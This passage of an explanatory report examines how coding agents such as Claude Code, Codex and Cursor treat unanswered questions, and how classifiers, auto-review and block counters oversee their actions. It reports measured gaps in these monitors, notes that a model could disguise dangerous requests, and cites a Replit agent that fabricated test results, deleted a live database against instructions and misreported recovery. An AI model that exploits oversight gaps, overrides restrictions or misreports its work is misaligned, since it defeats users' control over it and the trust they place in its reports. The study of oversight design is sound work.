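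Users running several agents at once could easily miss the countdown. Suppose a user checks five sessions in turn, for 30 seconds each. When a question appears, there is a 20 per cent chance that the user is already watching that session and a 40 per cent chance that they will reach it within the next minute. The other 40 per cent of questions time out before the user sees them.

### How users found out

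Anthropic did not mention the timer in the thirty changelog entries for version 2.1.198, although it routinely lists changes to AskUserQuestion. Aleksey Nogin, a user, reported the behaviour on 2 July on GitHub, where Anthropic tracks bugs. Within an hour another user had posted a way to change the timer through an undocumented setting. The report eventually drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. Anthropic released version 2.1.199 while the report was open and did not mention the timer in that version's 24 changelog entries either.

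The blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes a user's experience of the timer before learning it existed. Claude Code asked the user which approach to take, then picked one and started work while the user was still thinking. This happened three times before the user stopped suspecting a glitch and looked for a cause. The post is dated 9 July, several days after Anthropic had changed the default, so the user had probably been running an older version.

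Anthropic made that change in version 2.1.200, about two days after Nogin's report. According to Anthropic's release note, questions "no longer auto-continue by default", but users can turn on a timer. They can set it to 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

Accounts differ on what happens when the optional timer runs out. Tsukuboshi (2026) writes in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the program takes whichever option is selected on screen at that moment. According to the message that Alders found, the model chooses. A model can at least compare how easy the options would be to undo, whereas the selected option may just be the first in the list.

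### Why Anthropic added the timer

Thariq, the Anthropic engineer responsible for the tool, explained the change on the discussion site Hacker News after Alders published the analysis. Thariq said that people gave models longer jobs as the models improved, and that many users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking those jobs. Thariq also said the timer had received good feedback inside Anthropic. This account contradicts nocode.tech's description of the timer as a feature nobody had asked for.

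If a user starts an eight-hour job at 11 pm and the agent stops to ask a question at 11.10, the user wakes up and finds only ten minutes of work done. Alders agreed that this was a real problem. Alders had left Claude Code with what should have been hours of work and come back to a question it had asked early on. Another user in the thread said sessions of one to five days were typical for some of their tasks.

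Thariq also said that AskUserQuestion was not originally meant as a safety gate. The model decides when to ask, so the tool offers little protection when the model doesn't realise an action is dangerous. One commenter argued that real protection has to come from outside the model. For example, a user could run the agent in an environment with no access to the company's database.

Some users thought continuing was the right default. They argued that the models were good enough to choose a sensible option and that users could correct the result afterwards.

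### Why users objected

Other users had deliberately built questions into their work as stopping points. Matins (2026), a newsletter that follows Claude Code's releases, reports that auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, had been silently skipping questions even when a user's workflow called for them. Anthropic fixed that in May, but six weeks later the timer meant that the agent could again go ahead without an answer.

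The most serious objection concerned people who turn permission prompts off or approve commands such as "deploy" in advance. The timer exempted permission prompts, but this didn't protect these users because they would never see one. Alders argued that a question was then the last safeguard between the agent and a live system.

These users had chosen to remove the other checks, and Anthropic warns that bypassing permissions offers no protection. But Anthropic also reports that users accept 93 per cent of manual permission prompts, so the prompts may provide little protection even for people who keep them. Users may think more about a question that offers two real alternatives than about another request to press "yes".

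Thariq accepted much of the criticism and acknowledged that the tool had become a safety gate for some users. Thariq wrote that the timer should have been opt-in from the start and mentioned in the changelog.

That settles how Anthropic should have introduced the timer, but not when an agent should use one. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that the tool handles three things: authorisation, missing information and preference. The sixty-second timer treated all three alike, but authorisation requires a person to say yes. An agent can often guess a preference, such as how to name a file, but it can't reliably guess missing information, such as which of two customers a change is for, however long it waits.

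### "Staging or production?"

Suppose an agent has updated a shop's website. At 6 pm it asks the user whether to install the new version on staging, a private copy used for testing, or on production, the site that customers use. The user wants staging but has gone home until 8 am. Three hours of work remain, of which only one depends on the answer. The other two are for tasks such as writing documentation.

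| Default on silence | What happens overnight | When the work is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, choosing staging | The agent does all the remaining work | 9 pm |
| Continue, choosing production | Customers use an untested version of the site | After the user has repaired the damage |
| Stop | Nothing | 11 am |
| Do other work | The agent does two hours of work and leaves the question open | 9 am |

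Continuing is the best default if the agent guesses correctly. It saves the user three hours the next morning compared with stopping, but only one compared with doing other work.

An agent with other useful work to do has less reason to guess. If it wrongly chooses production 5 per cent of the time, guessing is better than stopping as long as a mistake loses less than 60 hours, but better than doing other work only if a mistake loses less than 20 hours.

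The agent could also choose staging whenever nobody answers. If the user wanted production, the launch would be late, but it would also be late under the other two defaults. Continuing can therefore be a reasonable default when one option is easy to undo and the agent always chooses it. The message in version 2.1.198 contained no instruction to prefer such an option.

### Sixty seconds or ten minutes

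A timer can't distinguish a user who has left from one who is thinking. One Hacker News commenter looked up the answer to an agent's question in documentation on a second monitor, and by the time they turned back, the agent had continued without a reply.

Suppose users who are present take two minutes on average to answer, and that answers arrive at a constant rate.

| Time limit | Present users who answer in time | Time lost per question if the user is away |
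|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 39% | 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | More than 99% | 10 minutes |

If an eight-hour overnight job raises three questions, the ten-minute limit delays it by only half an hour in total. With these numbers, a longer timer would have solved most of the stalling problem while interrupting very few people who were still thinking about their answer.

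If the user is asleep, raising the limit from one minute to ten doesn't help, because the agent will still have to choose between staging and production without them.

### Codex: a timer that the model sets

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can set a time limit when it asks a question by entering a number of milliseconds in an optional field, autoResolutionMs. The program that displays the question may then settle it when that time is up. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for coding agents, describes a sixty-second countdown after which Codex selects an answer.

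A model could use this freedom well by allowing more time for harder or more important questions. But it has to judge importance correctly, and an overconfident model would allow too little time, as it would under the Electric Elves rule.

OpenAI limited the question dialog to Plan mode, in which Codex drafts a plan for the user to review. *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a request on OpenAI's forum, notes that a setting to allow the dialog in the default mode existed but was switched off and still under development. The restriction should make a wrong guess by Codex less harmful, because the user can catch it in the plan before any code changes.

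The timer was apparently a recent addition. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the technical documentation for programs that connect to Codex, described these requests as one to three short questions, and its section on them did not mention a timer. According to Mercer, the documentation included the field by the end of July.

Users had asked for a setting to turn the timer off, and on 31 July their request was still open. A commenter on Hacker News claimed that OpenAI was refusing to add one. Mercer describes two workarounds. A user can instruct the model never to set a time limit, but some users found that it sometimes still set one. A hook, a small program that runs before the question appears and deletes the time-limit field, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, though an update to Codex may break it. Mercer suggests testing the hook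 by having the model ask a harmless question and waiting 75 seconds.

OpenClaw, another agent program, gives a human ten minutes to approve certain requests, within a fixed overall limit. The model cannot change that limit through anything it writes in a request.

### Cursor: silence recorded as a skip

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In April 2026, a user found that the agent sometimes treated a question they hadn't touched as skipped and went ahead. Baillie (2026), in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, tested this by leaving eight sets of questions unanswered. All eight expired, after between 18 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes, with a median of about 2 hours 11 minutes. In an earlier overnight session, one set had expired after 44 seconds.

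Each time, the agent received the text "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", which Cursor also sent when a user pressed the Skip button. A user who presses Skip has seen the question and chosen to leave it to the agent, which a sleeping user has not done. The agent could not tell the two cases apart, so it treated silence as consent. Baillie warned that this was dangerous when the question was about deleting files or making other drastic changes.

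Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped connections. When a connection was idle for too long, it closed, and the program treated the missing answer as an empty one, which it converted into the text for a skipped question. In these cases, nobody had intended to set a time limit.

The screen also misled users by keeping the question open after the agent had moved on, so they could spend time answering it for nothing. One question expired while Baillie was typing, and the answers were lost. Another user woke their computer to find a questionnaire open on the screen, although the agent had already finished changing the files.

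Fixing the problem took more than one attempt. In June another user reported lost answers in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*. A staff member replied that Cursor had removed the automatic skip and that the user's version should already include the fix. The user then tested leaving the question untouched, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without submitting it. The question expired each time.

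Cursor's staff later told Baillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting, and that a question stays open even if the connection drops. Baillie had suggested a separate message for time-outs, but they did not add one because a skip should no longer occur unless the user chooses it. A separate message would still be useful, because another bug could produce an empty answer.

Claude Code's July message was better in this respect because it told the model the user might be away. Anthropic had earlier used the same sixty-second limit with the opposite default for developers who built Claude's agent into their own applications. If the application did not return the user's reply in time, Claude would assume the answer was no and try a different approach, according to a copy of older Anthropic documentation hosted on the site jaan-to. Anthropic's current documentation describes no such limit,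 and the agent pauses until it gets a reply.

### A factory product that continues after five minutes

HiveMQ sells software that connects industrial machines and lets AI agents act on their data, for example by changing an alarm threshold or stopping a production line. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent acts without approval unless the customer requires it. If the customer does, the agent by default waits five minutes for a reply and, if none comes, carries out the action "as if a person approved it".

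Customers can change the time limit and the default. "Reject" cancels the action, and "skip" leaves it out of the agent's current round of work. HiveMQ recommends rejection for high-impact actions, such as deleting records. It also warns that requests may expire unseen at night, and advises customers to let the agent continue without a reply only if it is acceptable for the action to go ahead unapproved.

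HiveMQ's documentation is unclear about whether a "controlled" action is blocked when no one answers. It says these actions run only after a person explicitly approves them. But it also says that the built-in default of continuing applies to any action without a more specific setting, and it tells customers to set controlled actions to "reject". An action that is only marked as controlled may therefore run without approval, so it is safest to set the rejection explicitly.

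One of HiveMQ's sample questions could also mislead the operator. It asks whether a threshold adjustment was appropriate, as though the agent had already made it, but the agent makes the change only after a reply or five minutes of silence. An operator who thinks the change has already happened may see no urgency in objecting, and if they don't reply in time, the agent makes the change.

Rejection isn't always the safe choice either. In another of HiveMQ's examples, an agent sends a request to stop a production line because a measurement has failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running. This avoids an expensive stop if the agent is wrong, but lets the factory continue making faulty goods if the agent is right.

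### Who sets the timer and who can change it

| Product | Who set the time limit | What the user saw | How the user could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.198 | Anthropic | A countdown for the last 20 seconds | Through a hidden setting |
| Codex, July 2026 | The model, for each question | A countdown | No official setting |
| Cursor before the fix | Nobody, when a connection dropped | A question that stayed open after it had expired | They couldn't |
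| HiveMQ | The customer, or HiveMQ if the customer set nothing | A request on the agent's page, with an optional notification | Through the agent's settings |

Since version 2.1.200, Claude Code has read the timer's limit from the user's personal settings and ignored the settings files that come with a project. This prevents a project downloaded from a stranger from turning the timer on through those files, but it also prevents a team from using them to keep the timer off for everyone. nocode.tech therefore advises managers to check each person's settings.

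The hidden setting still worked in mid-July and overrode the official one. So someone who had used it on 2 July to lengthen the wait, and later chose "never" in the menu, could still have had a timer running.

Anthropic has since tightened control over who can answer for the user. According to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), a change on 9 November made Claude Code reject replies to its questions that contain an undocumented field called afkTimeoutMs. The change affects other programs that run Claude Code and pass on the user's answers. On the same day, Anthropic stopped customers' add-on scripts in Cowork cloud sessions from replacing a user's answer before the model reads it.

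Three days earlier, Anthropic had added an option for permission prompts that removes the wait. With it on, Claude Code immediately refuses any action that would normally need the user's permission, and the agent carries on with its turn. This is close to the "do other work" default in the staging example, except that the request doesn't stay open for the user to answer later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode would become the standard setting on most of its paid plans, which means fewer permission prompts. For many users, the agent may then stop to consult them mainly when it has a question, even if they never chose to turn permissions off.

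## Coding agents that call a person after a set number of blocked actions

Claude Code's auto mode limits how many times an agent can be blocked before a person is asked, while the question timers in Claude Code and Codex limit how long an agent waits. A second AI model, called the classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. The agent then has to find another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

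These coding agents can keep working until a classifier has blocked a set number of their actions, and then they must call a person. The period starts with the first blocked action and may last ten seconds or several hours, depending on how often the classifier blocks the agent.

### From proposal to refusal

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clear old files out of a company's cloud storage. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what happens to each action the agent proposes:

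1. Claude Code compares the action with the user's own rules, which may allow it, ban it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in its project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. Everything else, including most commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier approves, the action runs. If it doesn't, the agent learns that the action was blocked and carries on working.

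Each refusal comes with an instruction to respect the block and look for a safer path, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't read the results of commands either, because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. As a result, it sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier may not be able to tell whose job it is.

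### Two counters

In the storage example, the agent might propose deleting a folder that other teams use, then the folder's backups, then every file older than a year. If the classifier blocks all three, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action in the prompt.

Now suppose that the classifier blocks only every tenth action it reviews.

| Reviewed action | Verdict | Blocks in a row | Blocks in the session |
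|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Allowed | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Blocked | 1 | 1 |
| 11 to 19 | Allowed | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | Blocked | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | Blocked | 1 | 20 |

Any allowed action resets the first counter to zero, so it never passes one. The second counter, a running total, keeps rising until Claude Code asks the user at the 200th action, then returns to zero. If the agent sends an action for review every fifteen seconds, reaching the 200th takes 50 minutes. Users cannot change either limit.

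The first limit catches an agent that keeps trying to get past the same obstacle. The second catches one that occasionally oversteps during otherwise useful work. Random errors by the classifier seldom trigger either. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic reports, the chance that it blocks three particular harmless actions in a row is about one in 16 million, and twenty wrongful blocks take 5,000 harmless actions on average. Repeated blocks therefore usually have a common cause. Anthropic says the classifier is usually missing information about the user's systems, such as which storage the company owns.

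Neither counter goes up when the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action. The counters also don't count harmful edits inside the project folder or commands the user has approved in advance, because these normally skip the classifier. An agent that has misunderstood its task can also work all night in the wrong direction without being blocked.

### When nobody is there

Developers also run Claude Code from scripts, where it can't show a prompt. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

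When no person answers, the agent now continues without the blocked action instead of stopping. A few needless blocks no longer waste a night's work, but the counters no longer stop an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions, which leaves only the classifier to stop it.

Since version 2.1.302, these runs have started in manual mode by default. Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance.

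### Anthropic's tests of the classifier

The classifier's quick first stage errs toward blocking, and its slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
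| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most needless blocks but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The most relevant miss rate is the 17 per cent, because it was measured on actions from real work. That sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

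Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier with invented cases. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

### Approval fatigue and the new default

Whether a 17 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but argues that few people do.

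By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

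The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it allowed a command that the tester had refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose company's data is at risk.

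Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default because of these results, starting on 14 August with new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In the latest versions of Claude Code, it is the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

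People who had already chosen a mode kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Some of them were already working without permission prompts, which were turned off at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions. The change mainly affected people who had never chosen a mode. Claude Code had been asking them before most commands, and now it asked only after repeated blocks.

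### Codex: review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit its project and run local commands. It must ask before it does anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website. Since April 2026, users have been able to turn on auto-review, which lets a separate AI agent approve or refuse each request. Cursor added a similar mode to its command-line agent in June.

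Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists its inputs as the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their results. After a refusal, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and must either find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use.

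| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved the action | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent went too far. It caught 99.3 per cent of attacks that used hidden instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure was 90.2 per cent when other kinds of attack, such as deleting data, were included. These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the companies used different test sets.

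Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security. It does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox, and a model that hides its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless.

Codex also limits repeated refusals. It ends the agent's turn, meaning its current stretch of work, after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The second limit depends on how frequent refusals are, whereas Claude Code's session total will eventually interrupt any session that keeps producing them. If the reviewer refuses every fourth request, Codex stops at the 40th request and Claude Code asks the user at the 80th. If the reviewer refuses every tenth, the last 50 reviews never contain more than five refusals, so Codex can continue indefinitely, while Claude Code asks the user after 200 requests.

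A user can overrule a refusal in Codex, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

### When the request is vague

Both companies' tests show better results than an independent one. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the agents 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits. One request was to delete old files from a range of projects, without specifying whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own.

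Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went too far (54 per cent) and blocked 19 of the 52 permitted ones (37 per cent). Codex's reviewer approved 78 of the 84 actions that went too far (93 per cent) and blocked 12 of the 116 permitted ones (10 per cent).

The counters offer little protection because so few harmful actions are blocked. If each decision were independent, three harmful actions in a row would all be blocked about 10 per cent of the time in Claude Code and less than 0.1 per cent of the time in Codex.

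However, the test is hard for the reviewers because 132 of the 143 harmful actions, across the three products Yang and colleagues tested, broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands. The researchers therefore added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change and had the products review the same actions again.

| | Harmful actions approved, original request | Harmful actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
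|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from the first run because the researchers repeated the test. When the agents redid the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a harmful action. A clear instruction at the start may prevent more harm than changing how many blocked actions trigger a call to a person. However, the stated limits came from the answer key, and a real user might leave something out.

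### How long the agents run

The limits matter most in long runs, which are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures each turn in Claude Code from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The user may have been watching throughout, so these figures don't measure how long the agent worked unsupervised.

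Experienced users relied less on manual approval but interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic thinks this suggests that experienced users monitor the work instead of approving each step. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

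Claude Code also limits itself by stopping to ask the user questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. It may ask less often now, because auto mode encourages it to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

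Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Some of that difference may be because users at that point had chosen auto mode themselves and may have had longer jobs. At 10 pm, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent that worked until 5 am and produced three proposed code changes.

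### Three tries before anyone has to answer

One objection is that an agent can attempt something dangerous several times before a person has to decide. If the classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 43 per cent, assuming the attempts are equally dangerous and the verdicts independent. If Claude Code called the user after the first block, the agent would get only one unsupervised attempt, and the chance would be 17 per cent.

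The risk should be lower in practice, because a blocked agent usually tries something safer. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. Claude Code shows a notification for each block, so a user who is watching can step in early.

Both companies reply that more prompts would make people less careful. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users turn off the sandbox or write rules that allow almost anything. Anthropic also argues that a needless block should make the agent retry once rather than end a long job.

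The evidence on approval fatigue is a good reason not to ask about every action, but a weak reason to wait until the third block. In OpenAI's snapshot, asking after every refusal would have meant seven interruptions in 10,000 actions instead of three, which is still far fewer than 720 and unlikely to wear anyone out. Vorwerck reports that only about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto contained any block. A better argument for waiting is that the user may be asleep, so a single needless block could stop the work until morning. That argument doesn't apply when the user is at the keyboard, yet Claude Code's limits are the same in both cases.

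Users can choose a stricter rule for the actions that worry them most. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to require a prompt before, for example, every upload of code to a shared repository, while keeping auto mode on for everything else. Some engineers switch out of auto mode instead, including one at Gusto who does so when working on live systems and checks each of the agent's commands by hand.

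## What an agent should do inside the window

In the cases so far, designers set the time limits and counts, but the agent still has to decide how to use the time before it reaches a limit. It can keep trying to solve the problem, ask a person early, or ask and then work on something else. The stopping rules from Electric Elves cover how long to wait for an answer, but not what to do while waiting.

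### Asking without stopping work

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* analyses an agent that lacks one piece of information. In its running example, the agent must choose a supplier for a manager but doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

Time is divided into equal periods. In each period, the agent can search the records for an answer or do one step of work that doesn't depend on the answer, but not both. It can also send the manager a question, which stays open until the manager gets to it. The agent may keep working or searching while it waits, and if it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

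The agent incurs a penalty for each period the task remains unfinished, each search, each question it sends (for the interruption), and each answer the manager gives. In this example, the penalty is 0.1 for a search and 1 for each of the others. The manager is available in half of all periods. The records contain the answer half the time, and a single search is enough to determine whether they do. The table compares the average total penalty of two plans.

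| | Search first, ask only if that fails | Ask at once, search if the manager is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One step of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent with one step of work left searches first and succeeds, it needs one more period to finish, for a total cost of 2.1. If the search fails, it has to ask, and the total cost averages 5.1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average cost of searching first is 3.6.

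If the agent asks at once, there is a 50 per cent chance that the manager answers in the first period, while the agent does its remaining work, and the total cost is 3. If the manager is unavailable, the agent searches instead, and the total cost averages 4.1. The average cost of asking at once is therefore 3.55.

Having other work therefore makes it better to ask sooner, because the agent loses nothing while it waits. The manager then answers 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, so an agent that asks more often may be using the manager's time well. The saving here is tiny, and with these costs the order of the two plans reverses only if the chance that the records hold the answer is between 42 and 52.5 per cent. But when the researchers allowed repeated searches, one more step of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings they examined.

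This result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If asking meant giving up the search, asking at once would lead to an average loss of 4.0, and the agent should search first.

### When to stop searching

Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. Let *p* be the initial probability that it is there, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if so. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

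q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose the agent has already asked, has no other work, and the person is unavailable. Another search is worthwhile if

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

where *η* is the cost of an answer, *w* the cost of each period of delay, *a* the chance that the person is available in a given period, and *c* the cost of a search. The bracket is what a successful search saves, namely the person's effort in answering and an average wait of 1/*a* periods.

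In one of the paper's examples, *p* is 0.6, *α* and *a* are 0.5, *η* and *w* are 1, and a search costs 0.1.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving | Search again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 | No |

How soon the agent should first ask depends on the penalty for interrupting someone. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If the penalty is 8, the agent should ask after three failures, and if it is 60, after six. At 60, the agent searches longer than it would if it had already asked, because finding the answer can still avoid the interruption.

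### Several agents and one person

A person who oversees several agents can answer only one question at a time, so each question delays the others. The person shouldn't always answer the most urgent question first. Suppose, for example, that three agents have no other work and the person is always available. Agent A loses 4 units for each period of delay, agent B loses 1 unit and agent C loses half a unit. There is a 75 per cent chance that the records hold A's answer and a 10 per cent chance that they hold B's, but they never hold C's. The expected total losses are as follows.

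| Agents waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B, the person should help A first, because delaying A is more harmful. When C joins, the person should help B first while A searches. A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to help C in the next period. No ranking based on scoring each question separately can get both cases right.

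The proposed method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, first calculates what each task would cost if its agent had a person to itself. For every pair of tasks, it then adds the extra cost of sharing one person. If both agents can only wait for an answer, that extra cost is the lower of their delay costs multiplied by the average wait for the person. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the extra cost is 1 × 2 = 2 units.

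In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, this policy's average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules: always ask about the most urgent task, always ask in random order, or search once and then ask. Most of that gain came from choosing well between searching and asking for each task, as a version that ignored the other agents had a cost only about 1 per cent higher. Coordination mattered more in larger groups, reducing cost by 12 per cent with 48 tasks.

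The model doesn't let the agent guess and redo the work if the guess was wrong, though real agents often do this. It also assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent has good estimates of how often the person is available. When the researchers set these estimates too low, the policy's cost rose to 10 per cent above the minimum in the worst case.

### Errors that come in clusters

An agent may need supervision even when it has no question to ask. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) examine when a supervisor should take over a task from an AI agent, how closely to check its work, and when to hand the task back. They start from the idea that one mistake often leads to another. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test edits the wrong file, and the result of that edit misleads it further.

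They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. There are two kinds of incident: false beliefs about the project, and actions that are impossible or not allowed. The rate of incidents of kind *i* at time *t* is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

Here *μᵢ* is the normal rate. The sum runs over all past incidents, each of kind *j* at time *s*, and *φᵢⱼ* is the risk each one still adds, which fades with time.

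Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent normally makes 0.2 errors an hour and that each error raises this rate by one an hour, an increase that halves every 30 minutes. After two errors in quick succession, the expected rate is 2.2 an hour. If there are no more errors, it falls to 0.7 after an hour and about 0.3 after two. A supervisor who takes over when the rate passes 2 and hands back when it drops below 0.5 would keep control for about 80 minutes. The gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching, which would waste time on hand-overs.

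Claude Code's counters are cruder versions of this memory, because a past block counts either in full or not at all.

Yan and colleagues found, in two sets of records, that a model that used past errors predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. The first set had 163 coding sessions, of which they held back 78, containing 52 incidents, for testing. The second had 950 runs of agents under conflicting goals, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. The evidence is preliminary, since the labels in the first set were provisional and the researchers had tried other versions of the model first. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task can produce several errors independently.

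The researchers then trained a program on simulated projects to decide when to switch control. It did better overall than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. Constant human control gave the best final quality at the highest cost, while constant AI control gave the lowest quality at the lowest cost. But the simulation assumed that the human was more reliable, that checking stops errors from spreading, and that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. Yan and colleagues note that errors can build up before a takeover if detection is slow, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. A long work-first window delays detection in this way if the agent reports nothing until the end.

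Yan and colleagues also cite a case in which earlier errors might have served as a warning. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which had already made up data and test results, deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. They still regard permissions, and keeping test systems separate from live ones, as the first defence, with supervision for whatever risk remains.

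Errors can spread between agents too. According to their review, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied six multi-agent systems and found that one planted error could spread through the group and lead it to agree on something false. Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that invented content faded as it passed along the chains of agents they tested, although accurate information was lost as well. If several agents all relied on the same earlier message, their agreement is therefore a poor reason to skip asking a person.

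### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes an agent that pursues the wrong goal, perhaps because instructions hidden in a website misled it, from one that understands the task but carries it out badly. To avoid the first problem, the model should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To avoid the second, it should limit side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

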